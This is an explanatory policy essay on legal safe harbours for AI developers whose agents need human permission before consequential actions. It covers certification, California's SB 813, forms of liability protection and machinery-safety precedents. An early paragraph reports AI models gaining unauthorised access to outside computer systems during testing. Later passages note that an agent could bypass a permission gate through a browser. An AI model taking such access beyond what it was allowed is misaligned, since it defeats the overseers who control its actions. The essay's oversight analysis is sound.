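# Safe-harbour standards for AI developers: requiring human permission for consequential actions, and verifying it

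## What a safe-harbour standard is and who does what in one

A safe harbour is a legal rule that reduces or removes liability for anyone who meets certain conditions. A safe-harbour standard for artificial intelligence (AI) sets those conditions as requirements for an AI system. A developer whose system meets them gets some legal protection if the system later causes harm and somebody sues. An independent certifier, rather than the developer, examines the system and issues a certificate if it meets the requirements. *Conformity assessment*, a guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes a certificate as written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements.

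Such a standard could cover almost anything, from data security to bias. A legislature might choose to require that an AI system get a person's permission before it takes a consequential action, meaning one that the standard lists because of its cost, its irreversibility or its effect on others. Checking that systems follow this rule takes much more work than writing it. Some of the institutions that could do the checking are already taking shape in the United States. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes laws enacted that year in California and Connecticut under which the state recognises independent verification organisations (IVOs), the American name for bodies that assess AI systems.

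The question became pressing in the summer of 2026, when AI systems from two leading laboratories gained unauthorised access to outside computers. In July, OpenAI systems breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which drew on the technical report OpenAI released on 26 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts three incidents, reported on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both cases arose in testing, and Anthropic's models were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards, so neither case shows how a finished commercial product behaves. But Anthropic found its three incidents only by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says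 its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026).

### How an agent acts

An agent is an AI system that acts through software tools, for example by sending messages, paying bills or changing records. Most agents are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text and can take such actions only through the tools.

The developer therefore surrounds the model with ordinary software and gives the model a list of tools. One tool might be "pay supplier", which needs an account number, an amount and an invoice number. A tool call is a request in the model's output to use a tool, written in the agreed format with these details filled in. The software reads the call, attaches the company's login credentials and sends the instruction to the bank. The bank receives a valid order from an account holder and moves the money. The software then feeds the bank's reply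 back to the model as more text, the model produces its next call, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

The model's call is only a line of text and has no effect until the software forwards it. This makes a permission requirement feasible, because the developer can place a permission gate at that point. The gate is software outside the model that blocks a consequential action until a valid approval is present. It only helps if every route to the bank passes through it. An agent that can also operate a web browser might pay through the bank's website without calling "pay supplier".

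In an invented case, a manufacturer uses an AI purchasing agent that reads invoices, writes to suppliers, changes supplier records and makes payments. It takes 20,000 actions a month, of which 600 are consequential. That is 3 per cent, or nearly thirty each working day. The other 19,400 include matching invoices to orders and asking suppliers for delivery dates. The consequential actions include large payments. They also include changes to a supplier's bank details, because such a change redirects every later payment to that supplier, even though it moves no money on the day.

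### Permission before, intervention during, review after

"Human oversight" can mean very different arrangements, so a standard that uses the phrase without specifying which one leaves the main question open. Suppose that at seven on a Friday evening, after everyone in finance has gone home, the purchasing agent produces a call to pay $40,000 into an account that appeared in the supplier's record that afternoon.

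If the company requires permission before the action, the system holds the payment until Monday, when the approver, the person whose permission the system must obtain, says yes or no. If the company relies on being able to intervene, the payment goes out on Friday because nobody is there to stop it. If the company relies on review, the payment also goes out on Friday, and somebody notices it in the records on Monday or at the end of the month, when the money may be impossible to recover.

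The practical difference is that a permission rule blocks an action if people do nothing, while the other two arrangements let it through. This makes permission much stronger for the 600 consequential actions, but also burdensome, since somebody has to stop and look thirty times a day.

Intervention and review are still useful. Intervention suits actions that take time. If the agent is writing to 300 suppliers one after another and a buyer spots a wrong price in the tenth letter, she can stop the remaining 290. A bank transfer that completes in seconds leaves no time to intervene. Review is the only practical way to monitor the 19,400 routine actions, and it is also how a company would discover that a consequential action had gone ahead without permission, or that an approver was agreeing to everything. But review cannot prevent the first bad payment. A developer could satisfy a loosely worded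 oversight clause by checking the logs once a month, so a drafter who wants to require permission has to say so explicitly.

### What the certificate is about

A certifier can examine an organisation's management process, a model, or a deployed system. Buyers regularly confuse the three, but only an examination of the deployed system can establish that the agent waits for permission.

A management-process certificate concerns how an organisation runs itself, including whether it assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects mistakes. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) warns that people often mistake such certificates for product certificates. Dougherty, in *Standards and Conformity Assessment*, lists separate standards for the bodies that issue them, ISO/IEC 17021 for those that certify management systems and ISO/IEC 17065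 for those that certify products. The firm that built the purchasing agent could hold a valid management certificate even if the agent's permission gate failed to block anything. As Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue at length in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, evidence about process doesn't establish the results of the steps a developer took.

Testing the model provides better evidence. A laboratory can give the model simulated purchasing tasks and count how often it requests approval before making a payment call. This gives useful information about one component, but the same model may be used in hundreds of products. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applicants in one place and drafts emails in another, where only the first use may warrant independent assessment. The model's developer cannot know whether the manufacturer has set the agent's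 payment limit at $500 or $5 million, or whether the approver is the finance director or a temporary employee. Papakonstantinou and colleagues object more generally that a model evaluation does not cover who uses a system, for what purpose or under what oversight.

The gate, the credentials and the approver come together only in the deployed system, so a permission requirement has to apply to that system, which makes the certificate narrow. Kalkar and colleagues would have the certifier record the version assessed, its components and integrations, its permitted and excluded uses, the external tools that affect its performance, the controls around it and the allocation of human decision authority. A finding would apply only to this certified configuration, the usual term for the exact combination of model version, tools, access rights, controls and uses that a certificate covers. If the manufacturer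 gives its agent a new tool, or the agent's supplier switches to a newer model, the old certificate no longer covers the system. Such changes will be frequent. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading laboratories, so a developer that adopted every release would change its configuration about six times during a one-year certificate.

American legislation has mostly focused on models rather than systems. In Kalkar and colleagues' survey, the Illinois audit law and the two federal proposals focus on models and catastrophic risks, California's law focuses primarily on models, and Connecticut's pilot is the only enacted scheme aimed squarely at systems. A law focused on models could require excellent tests of a model without addressing whether anyone approved the $40,000 payment.

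The Schwartz Reisman Institute report recommends joint certification, which would examine both a specific product and the management system behind it, on the ground that AI products contain substantial unknowns. This seems right for a permission requirement. A test can establish that the permission gate works when tested, but whether it keeps working depends on whether the organisation regularly checks it.

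### From requirement to court

Someone with the authority to do so must first set the requirement. The Schwartz Reisman Institute report argues that government should do this, because standards bodies have no democratic mandate to decide what society wants from AI. It predicts that without government direction, standards will either overreach or leave too much to each company's choice. It cites a catalogue of more than 170 frameworks for "ethical AI" as a sign of what that choice leads to.

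A standards body then turns the requirement into a standard, a document whose clauses a certifier can test. For example, the requirement that people approve consequential actions might become a clause that the system sends no payment above $5,000 unless the record shows that a named approver approved that payee and that amount. Many respectable documents lack such clauses. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute report, most published guidance on ethical AI was never meant as a basis for certification, and people are already misusing much of it for that purpose.

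The next step is conformity assessment, which means checking the product against the standard. A draft of ISO/IEC 17067, a standard from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, divides this work into selection and determination, then review, decision and attestation, then surveillance. For the purchasing agent, the certifier would select the version to examine and the payments to attempt, and determine by testing whether the gate worked. It would review the results against the standard, decide, and attest to the decision by issuing a certificate. Surveillance means checking later whether the certificate should remain valid.

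An accreditor checks that the certifier is competent. ISO notes that accreditation is not compulsory in ordinary commerce and that a certifier without it may still be reputable. The case for requiring accreditation is stronger when a certificate can change the outcome of a lawsuit. California's SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a comparable job to the state's Government Operations Agency, which has until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them. In Connecticut, the consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers for the pilot, according to an official analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026).

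| Role | What it does | In the purchasing case |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Sets the requirement and the legal value of a certificate | Passes a law that rewards human approval of consequential actions |
| Standards body | Writes clauses that a certifier can test | Drafts the clauses on payments and bank details |
| Developer | Builds the system and applies for the certificate | The software firm that sells the agent |
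| Deployer | Puts the system to use | The manufacturer, which sets payment limits and appoints approvers |
| Certifier | Tests the system, then issues, refuses or withdraws the certificate | Attempts payments without approval and records what happens |
| Accreditor | Checks and approves certifiers | Confirms that the certifier knows how to test payment agents |
| Regulator | Enforces the law | Investigates if the agent pays without approval |
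| Court | Decides who is liable | Hears the claim over the lost $40,000 |

Kalkar and colleagues want these roles kept separate, so that no one applies rules they set or polices their own application of the rules. The hardest part is keeping the certifier independent of the developer, because somebody has to pay for the certifier's work.

The developer wants the legal protection, but much of what the certifier needs to see belongs to the deployer. The manufacturer could raise the payment limit, or let an approver share her password with the whole office, and the software firm might never hear of it. A third company may well have trained the model and licensed it to the software firm. The Schwartz Reisman Institute report found no agreement on who is responsible for what across these layers, or on whom an auditor should approach to verify a given claim. A standard on human permission therefore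 has to specify both for each of its requirements.

Finally, the law determines how much legal effect a certificate has. Suppose the $40,000 went to a fraudster and the manufacturer sues the software firm. The court would want to know whether the certificate covered the configuration in use that Friday, whether it was still valid, and whether the standard dealt with payments of this kind. If all three are true, the statute determines the certificate's effect, which could range from a complete defence to one piece of evidence among many. California has chosen a modest effect. Under SB 813, an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm, and no developer has to undergo one. On a strict definition this is less than a safe harbour, because a court could fully consider the audit and still hold the developer liable for the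 entire loss.

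## What legal protection a certificate should earn

California's rule that an audit is relevant but not conclusive is the weakest of five forms of protection a legislature could attach to a certificate. Immunity is the strongest, and an affirmative defence, a rebuttable presumption and a cap on damages lie in between. Firms invoke these protections only after harm has occurred, so the injured person or their insurer bears any loss the certified firm does not pay for, unless another defendant can be made to pay.

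### Five forms of protection

Suppose the purchasing agent changes a supplier's bank details without asking anyone. Over the next quarter the manufacturer sends $2 million to a fraudster and recovers none of it. The software firm that sold the agent has a certificate, but the manufacturer sues it for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care.

If the developer has immunity, the court dismisses the claim. The manufacturer bears the full $2 million loss and may never learn why the permission gate failed, because the case can end before either side has to hand over documents.

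An affirmative defence also defeats the claim, but the firm would first have to prove that the certificate was valid on the day and covered the configuration in use. If the firm had switched the agent to a newer model a week earlier, the defence would fail and an ordinary negligence case would follow. If the defence succeeds, the manufacturer again bears the whole loss, even if it can show that the firm was careless.

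Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the firm took reasonable care until the manufacturer produces evidence to the contrary. An engineer's email warning that the agent could reach supplier records through its web browser might be enough. The statute determines how much evidence the manufacturer needs. Some presumptions disappear once the claimant produces credible contrary evidence, while others stand until the claimant persuades the court that they are wrong. The first kind changes less than it seems to, because a claimant in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness.

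A cap on damages limits how much a developer owes without changing how fault is decided. If the cap is $500,000 and the manufacturer wins, it recovers $500,000 of its $2 million loss and bears the rest. Had it lost only $400,000, the cap would have made no difference. A cap can therefore be the weakest form of protection when losses are small and come close to immunity when they are catastrophic.

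If the certificate is only admissible evidence, the firm shows it to the court, the manufacturer challenges it, and the judge or jury decides how much weight it deserves. The court then applies ordinary negligence law to decide who bears the loss.

Most of this would happen in settlement talks, because both sides bargain according to what they expect a court to do. A firm with a strong defence can offer the manufacturer very little, and the manufacturer may have to accept it.

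### How California's safe harbour shrank

California's SB 813 went through three of these forms in eighteen months. When Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill in early 2025, his office said developers would become eligible for certain legal protections in exchange for voluntary certification. The version of 26 March 2025 made a certificate an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury and property damage, except claims of intentional misconduct. The state's attorney general would designate private bodies, called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", to certify developers. The law firm Pillsbury called the result a "certification shield" and advised companies to include certification in their litigation and insurance planning.

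The protection did not get through its first committee. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis prepared for the hearing of 29 April, described the defence as "near total immunity". One problem was that anyone sued over a certified system could use the defence, not only its developer. The analysis gives the example of a company that buys certified self-driving software for its fleet, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from either the developer or the fleet company, because neither had meant to hurt anyone.

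The committee's staff also worried about the incentives the defence would create. If only intentional misconduct forfeits the protection, a deployer is better off not looking for dangers, since whatever it finds could be used to prove intent. A developer would have little reason to exceed the certifier's minimum. Certifiers would compete for customers and could win them by lowering their standards. A coalition of advocacy groups added that the defence would hold even while a certifier was withdrawing the certificate.

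I find the objection of the Consumer Attorneys of California, which the analysis also quotes, harder to answer than any of these.

Courts can already consider whether a defendant followed a respected standard, so complying with a good one will help a developer without any special statute. Injured people should not lose their claims because a certifier's standard was poor. The supporters quoted in the analysis argued that independent experts could write standards faster than government and that legal clarity would encourage adoption. These are decent arguments for certification, but much weaker ones for taking claims away from injured people.

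Business groups also opposed the bill, even though it included the shield. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" had no clear meaning, and the trade association TechNet wanted the state to rely on established standards bodies. Their opposition is some evidence that developers valued the protection less than its designers expected.

McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defence with a rebuttable presumption that covered developers only. A claimant could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Since claimants already have to prove carelessness, this amendment removed most of the protection. The committee then passed the bill by 10 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

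The California Senate Committee on Appropriations next considered the cost to the courts. Its analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), put an eight-hour court day at about $10,500 and warned that the presumption could make proceedings more complex. It also suggested that the presumption might encourage claims, which is odd because the presumption favours defendants. The committee held the bill on 23 May 2025, and it went no further that year.

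When the bill returned in January 2026, it apparently no longer included the presumption. The Senate floor analysis from that month lists the certifiers' duties and mentions no protection for certified developers, although its section on costs still repeats the old estimate for the presumption. The analysis doesn't explain the change. McNerney may have dropped the presumption to get the stalled bill moving, but that is a guess. TechNet still opposed the bill and now complained that the scheme lacked clear incentives.

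The sentence about evidence was added in July 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists it among several amendments that responded to "further stakeholder feedback", and gives no other explanation. The governor signed the bill on 9 September. It takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

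Under the final wording of section 8898.4, as reproduced by GovBuddy, the relevant fact is "the fact that an audit has been performed" in accordance with an identified standard. The system need not have passed, so a claimant could presumably use a bad audit against the developer. The final version also omits the July version's requirement that the audit be performed "on the system or model", so parties could dispute whether an audit of last year's configuration counts. The clause depends on standards identified under the act, so it may have little effect before the state agency's 2028 deadline. Under a separate provision, failing to comply with a standard does not by itself create liability.

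The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) describes another California measure, since enacted, that affects the same lawsuits. It stops a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The software firm could not defend against the $2 million claim by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it could still argue that the manufacturer's approver authorised the change, if the records support this. A permission gate can therefore shift a loss from developer to deployer even without a safe harbour, by recording who approved the action.

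It is unclear how courts will divide losses between the developer and the deployer. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that there are few precedents on who pays for harm caused by agents, and that a model's behaviour depends on both the developer and the user. A certificate that protects only the developer may therefore leave the injured person with a claim against the deployer. If the deployer is the injured person, as in the purchasing case, they can sue only the fraudster.

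### What other laws offer

Connecticut is starting with a voluntary pilot under HB 5222, passed in May 2026, according to Fathom, which sponsored SB 813 and hoped to become a certifier under it. A research institute, IMRP, must evaluate the pilot and make recommendations, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's official analysis. A legislature that waits for such an evaluation can find out whether verification prevents harm before deciding how much liability to waive in return.

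The two federal proposals would make audits compulsory. The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft in June 2026, would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year. A federal centre would review the results and could refer matters to the attorney general, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would also require an assessment every six months. Kalkar and colleagues list both as proposals, but Illinois has already enacted an audit requirement for the largest developers. Where the law compels an audit, the legislature does not need to offer developers protection from lawsuits to get them to take part, though it might still grant some for other reasons.

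A different federal proposal would weaken any safe harbour, because developers who get legal protection without a certificate have less reason to earn one. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers when third parties use their models unlawfully. Mondaq's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* notes that the proposal would not grant full immunity and leaves the exact limits unclear.

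Older cybersecurity laws show that a safe harbour can work without a certifier. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a business an affirmative defence to certain claims over data breaches if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The business must prove this in court after the breach. Under Connecticut's 2021 cybersecurity law, following a recognised framework protects a business only from punitive damages, the extra sum meant to punish a defendant, so the victim can still recover the actual loss. Texas's AI law gives a defence to some defendants who discover their own violations, for instance through testing, but only in actions by the state attorney general, not in private claims for damages.

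The "presumption of conformity" in the European Union's AI Act serves a different purpose from the presumption in the 2025 version of SB 813. Under Article 40, a high-risk system that meets an officially recognised technical standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers. This helps the provider show regulators that it has complied with the Act, but it does not create a presumption of reasonable care in a claim by someone the system has injured.

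The distinction between regulators and injured people also matters for the White House's November 2026 advice to federal agencies. In *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, Eastland (2026) reports that officials from the president's AI task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that AI companies would report critical incidents. The account comes from one official, who was unnamed because the meeting was private. A month earlier, the same task force had threatened companies with unspecified consequences if they failed to report and resolve incidents.

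An agency can decide not to fine a firm for what it reports, but the manufacturer can still claim its $2 million. The advice also rewards candour after a failure rather than holding a certificate. The two can conflict, because if a developer has a rebuttable presumption in its favour, an honest incident report may be the evidence that defeats it. A drafter who wants reports therefore has to make reporting a condition of keeping the protection.

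### Raising liability before reducing it

All these schemes reduce existing liability, whereas *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would first increase it. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from advanced technology. He argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. Developers of such systems would face strict liability, under which an injured person has to prove that the system caused the harm but not that anyone was careless. Safe harbours would then encourage developers to build more limited and controllable systems.

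Under the scheme in Appendix C of the essay, liability would be joint and several, so an injured person could collect the whole sum from any one of the responsible parties. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A developer would return to ordinary, fault-based liability if its system fell into one of several safe harbours. These cover weak systems, which perform below expert human level at their intended tasks; narrow systems, built for a fixed and limited set of tasks; passive systems, which can do little without direct human involvement; systems that their developers can show are safe and controllable; and systems that use less than a set amount of computing power. For all but the computing threshold, the developer would need an agency or an accredited auditor to approve its safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

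Appendix D adds regulation that becomes stricter as a system becomes strong in more of the three properties. A system that is weak in all three would face no special requirements. One that is strong in two would need registration before training and independent audits before deployment. One that is strong in all three would need the authorities to approve its safety plan before training began, and a cap on computing power would rule out the largest systems.

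Aguirre's safe harbours would be much better for injured people than the original SB 813, because they would leave in place the negligence claim that the bill took away. The manufacturer with the engineer's email could still win against a certified developer. Developers could nonetheless have a strong incentive to seek a safe harbour, because those outside it would face strict liability, which is expensive.

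Getting there would be difficult, because a legislature would have to impose strict liability on some of the industry's most valuable products, and somebody would have to decide where "high" autonomy or "broad" generality begins. The purchasing agent could be hard to classify. It has considerable autonomy, taking 19,400 actions a month without human approval, and although its job is narrow, it may run on a very general model. The best argument in its favour would be that it is controllable, and a permission gate that demonstrably blocks consequential actions would be a large part of the evidence.

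### When protection reduces harm

Supporters argue that legal protection gives developers certainty, which leads them to adopt safeguards and their customers to adopt AI. Opponents argue that injured people lose compensation and that developers stop improving once they meet the standard. A hypothetical example shows that either side can be right, depending on the numbers.

Suppose a firm's agents cause $20 million of harm a year and injured people recover half of that in court. Complying with a permission standard would cost the firm $5 million a year and reduce the harm by 40 per cent, to $12 million. The firm's liability would fall from $10 million to $6 million. That saves $4 million, which is less than the cost of complying, so the firm doesn't comply, even though doing so would prevent $8 million of harm for $5 million.

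Now suppose a certificate halves the remaining liability, to $3 million. Compliance saves the firm $7 million and costs $5 million, so the firm complies. Injured people receive only $3 million in compensation instead of $10 million, but there is much less harm, so uncompensated harm falls from $10 million to $9 million.

The margin is thin, and several plausible changes reverse it. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars a year.

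| Assumption | Does the firm seek the certificate or comply? | Total harm | Uncompensated harm |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| No protection | No | 20 | 10 |
| Protection halves liability | Yes | 12 | 9 |
| Protection removes one-fifth of liability | Yes | 12 | 7.2 |
| Immunity | Yes | 12 | 12 |
| Protection halves liability, but the standard cuts harm by only 20% | Yes | 16 | 12 |
| Protection halves liability; the certificate costs $1m and prevents nothing | Yes | 20 | 15 |
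| No protection, but injured people recover 70% of harm | Yes | 12 | 3.6 |
| Protection halves liability, and 70% would otherwise be recoverable | Yes | 12 | 7.8 |

Halving the liability is more generous than necessary, because the firm will comply as soon as protection removes slightly more than one-sixth of its remaining $6 million liability. Any further protection takes money from injured people without preventing more harm. If protection removes more than two-thirds of that liability, uncompensated harm rises above the original $10 million, although total harm is still lower than before.

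The quality of the standard matters even more. If liability is halved, the standard must cut harm by at least a third to keep uncompensated harm from rising. If it cuts harm by less than a quarter, compliance costs more than the harm it prevents. The worst case is a cheap certificate that achieves nothing, where the firm pays $1 million for it and saves $5 million in compensation it would otherwise have paid to people it injured. Developers would want such a certificate, so their demand is poor evidence that a standard works.

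The example also assumes that courts compensate only half the harm. If they compensated more than 62.5 per cent, the firm would comply without any protection, and a safe harbour would merely transfer money to it. Supporters of safe harbours therefore need to explain why the law shouldn't instead make it easier for injured people to win compensation. In the example, raising compensation to 70 per cent of the harm reduces harm as much as the safe harbour does and leaves only $3.6 million uncompensated. Supporters can reply that this reform may be slow, politically difficult and expensive in legal fees, none of which is included in the example.

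Customers could also make legal protection unnecessary by favouring certified firms. The firm would comply without protection if the certificate brought in slightly more than $1 million in additional profit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee similarly suggested that the reward for certification could be the trust of deployers, consumers and government buyers.

Certainty may be worth more to a firm than these averages imply. An expected liability of $10 million might be a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 million, which could bankrupt the firm. Such a firm might comply in return for a cap that applied only to very large losses. But injured people are also least able to absorb very large losses, so a cap would need insurance or a compensation fund to cover losses above it.

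If the certificate persuades customers to use the agents more, harm may grow with use. In the example, about 11 per cent more use brings uncompensated harm back to $10 million, and two-thirds more use brings total harm back to $20 million. The extra use presumably also does people some good, which a full calculation would have to include.

The objection about frozen standards is that the legal protection that rewards a firm for complying can also discourage later improvements. Suppose that after the firm complies, engineers find a fix that costs $2 million a year and prevents another $6 million of harm. Under ordinary liability, the fix would save the firm $3 million, so the firm would make it. With its liability halved, the firm would save only $1.5 million, so it would leave the problem alone unless the standard changed to require the fix.

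### Limits that suit a permission standard

These numbers are a reason to give developers as little legal protection as possible until there is evidence that the standard works. A legislature could begin with California's evidence rule and move to a rebuttable presumption if certified systems turn out to cause less harm. I would not go further for a permission standard, and even a presumption needs limits.

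The legal protection from a certificate should cover only the developer, as the amended SB 813 did, because the developer's certificate doesn't show how carefully a deployer runs the system. It should apply only to harm that the standard addresses. A certificate for permission gates, for example, is irrelevant to a claim that the agent leaked confidential prices. The protection should end when the developer learns that actions can bypass the gate but neither fixes the flaw nor warns its customers, since otherwise it would cover the carelessness that negligence law is meant to deter.

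An injured person also needs access to the approval records, because without them they may be unable to rebut the presumption. These records make a permission standard easier to tie to liability than a general standard of "heightened care". For each consequential action, the developer should be able to produce an approval that identifies the action, the approver and the time. If it cannot produce one for the change to the supplier's bank details, the presumption should immediately cease to apply, regardless of the certificate.

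## How standards bodies and regulators have handled similar requirements

Rules that make a machine wait for a person are much older than AI agents. Factories have followed them for decades with presses and robots, banks in the European Union have had one for online payments since 2019, and carmakers got one for lane changes in 2024. These rules are a good guide to how a permission standard would work, because people have had time to find ways around them. The AI standards published so far are mostly weaker. They tend to require that a person can step in, or that a company has documented how it supervises its systems, and neither requirement would have held back the $40,000 payment on Friday evening.

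### Machines that move only while somebody holds the control

ISO 12100, the basic international standard on machine safety, describes several controls that require a deliberate human act for a dangerous movement. The simplest is the hold-to-run control, which keeps a machine moving only while somebody presses it, so the machine stops if the operator lets go, faints or walks away.

A two-hand control stops an operator from starting a metal press with one hand while the other is under the tool. It requires both hands on separate buttons throughout the dangerous part of the stroke. ISO 13851, the standard for these controls, addresses specific ways people might cheat. In its most demanding type, the operator has to press the two buttons within half a second of each other and release both before the next stroke, so that nobody can wedge one button down and run the press with the other. Placing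 the buttons at least 260 millimetres apart prevents one hand from spanning them, and a gap of 550 millimetres stops people from using a hand and an elbow of the same arm.

An enabling device allows a robot to move but doesn't start the movement. A technician working close to the robot holds a three-position switch, and the robot can move only while the switch is in the middle position. Releasing the switch stops the robot, and so does squeezing it hard, since a frightened person may clench their hand instead of opening it. A separate control starts the movement. A permission gate should work in much the same way, so that a payment requires both the agent's call and the approver's separate consent.

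An inspector can check these requirements physically, by pushing the buttons six-tenths of a second apart to see whether the press moves, or by measuring the gap with a ruler. Few AI standards have clauses that are as easy to check.

The weakness of a two-hand control is that it shows only where the operator's hands are, not what the operator is thinking. It also protects only the person using it, so a colleague can still reach into the press. And people disable safety devices that slow them down. A survey published in 2006 by the federation of German accident insurers estimated that workers had bypassed more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or from time to time. A purchasing department under pressure to pay suppliers by Friday has the same motive to bypass an approval step. A drafter should assume that some approvers will share passwords or write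 a script that clicks "approve", and should specify tests for both.

### How often the control may fail

A stop button doesn't work if its wiring has failed, so ISO 13849-1 sorts the safety-related parts of machine controls into five performance levels, from a to e, according to how often they may fail dangerously. A dangerous failure leaves somebody unprotected, such as when a press keeps moving after the operator lets go of the control. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses four safety integrity levels (SILs). For systems in frequent or continuous use, the two scales correspond as follows.

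| Dangerous failures per hour | ISO 13849-1 level | IEC 61508 level | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | none | 1 to 11 years |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | SIL 1 | 11 to 38 years |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | SIL 1 | 38 to 114 years |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | SIL 2 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | SIL 3 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none | SIL 4 | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

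Under ISO 13849-1, the designer chooses the required performance level based on how bad the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could avoid it. Engineers then calculate whether the hardware reaches that level. They use test data on each component, the share of its own faults that the system detects, and whether a second circuit takes over when the first fails.

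IEC 61508 has separate bands, based on the chance of failure each time the system is needed, for safety systems needed no more than once a year. The purchasing agent's gate would handle about 7,200 consequential actions a year, so the hourly bands would apply.

These low rates are for a single installation. If the software firm sold its agent to 10,000 companies, and each gate failed at the worst rate SIL 2 allows, about 88 gates would fail every year. A certifier who accepts a failure rate for a product should also find out how many copies are in use.

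Software is harder, because it doesn't wear out. A relay fails at a more or less random time as its contacts age, but a programming mistake is present from the first day and causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur. If a permission gate misreads amounts in yen, it will misread all of them, for every customer, and a backup copy of the same program will make the same mistake. The average time between failures will depend mostly on how often customers make payments in yen.

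Testing would take too long to verify the failure rates in the table. To be 95 per cent confident that a program fails less than once in ten million hours, a tester needs about 30 million hours without a failure, or more than 3,400 years on one machine. Two NASA researchers, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, described this problem for aircraft software in 1993.

Assessors applying IEC 61508 therefore judge software largely by how carefully people developed it. For each SIL, the standard lists recommended techniques for specifying, writing, analysing and testing the program, with more demanding techniques at higher levels. Higher levels also require assessors who are more independent of the development team. Assessors look at specifications, reviews, test records and how the team handled later changes.

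Rating software by the procedures its developers followed is a compromise, because two teams can follow the same procedures and one can still introduce a bug that the other avoids. The link between a technique and a failure rate rests largely on expert judgement, so a claim that a program "meets SIL 2" (safety integrity level 2) describes how carefully it was developed, not its measured failure rate.

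Even this approach is very hard to apply to a language model, which has no detailed specification for a reviewer to compare with its code. IEC 61508 marks the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. But a permission gate is ordinary software and can be small, so a certifier can apply strict development rules to it and assume that the model will sometimes do the wrong thing.

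### Cars that ask before changing lane

The closest precedent for a permission requirement is *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers cars that steer, brake and accelerate while the driver remains responsible. It took effect on 22 September 2024. The regulation comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle regulations also apply in many countries outside Europe.

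Suppose a car on a motorway comes up behind a slow lorry. If the car's system needs the driver's confirmation to change lane, it displays a proposal and waits, and the car stays behind the lorry if the driver does nothing. If the system can start the manoeuvre itself, it only has to give notice, at least three seconds ahead where possible. The car then pulls out unless the driver stops it, so the driver's inaction counts as permission. The regulation also covers manoeuvres that the driver orders without a prompt from the system.

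The 2024 text had detailed rules for manoeuvres that the driver confirms. The system could propose one only for a justifiable reason, and the driver had to have enough time to respond. Even after the driver confirmed, the system could go ahead only if the lane was clear and the reason for the manoeuvre still existed. This rule would suit AI purchasing agents. If a supplier withdraws an invoice after an approver accepts the payment but before the money is sent, the gate should block the payment. For manoeuvres started by the system, the 2024 text left the specific requirements blank.

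The confirmation clauses fail to specify what the driver has to do to confirm. The machinery standards regulate even the distance between two buttons, whereas a carmaker apparently has to persuade the approval authority that its confirmation method is good enough.

A confirmation also means little if the driver is asleep, so the car has to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. Above 10 km/h, the system must warn a driver who has looked away for five seconds. It must strengthen the warning within another three seconds, and order the driver to take control within five seconds after that. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must begin a safe stop no later than ten seconds after the first strengthened warning. A driver could therefore look away for 18 seconds, or 650 metres at 130 km/h, before the car begins to stop. After more than one such stop, the carmaker must prevent the driver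 from switching the system back on until the car is restarted.

A driver can count as attentive again after looking back at the road for as little as 200 milliseconds, although carmakers must have a way to handle repeated short glances. UNECE acknowledges that driver monitoring cannot directly detect a driver whose mind is elsewhere. It would be just as hard to tell whether an approver who opened every payment request for a fifth of a second was paying attention.

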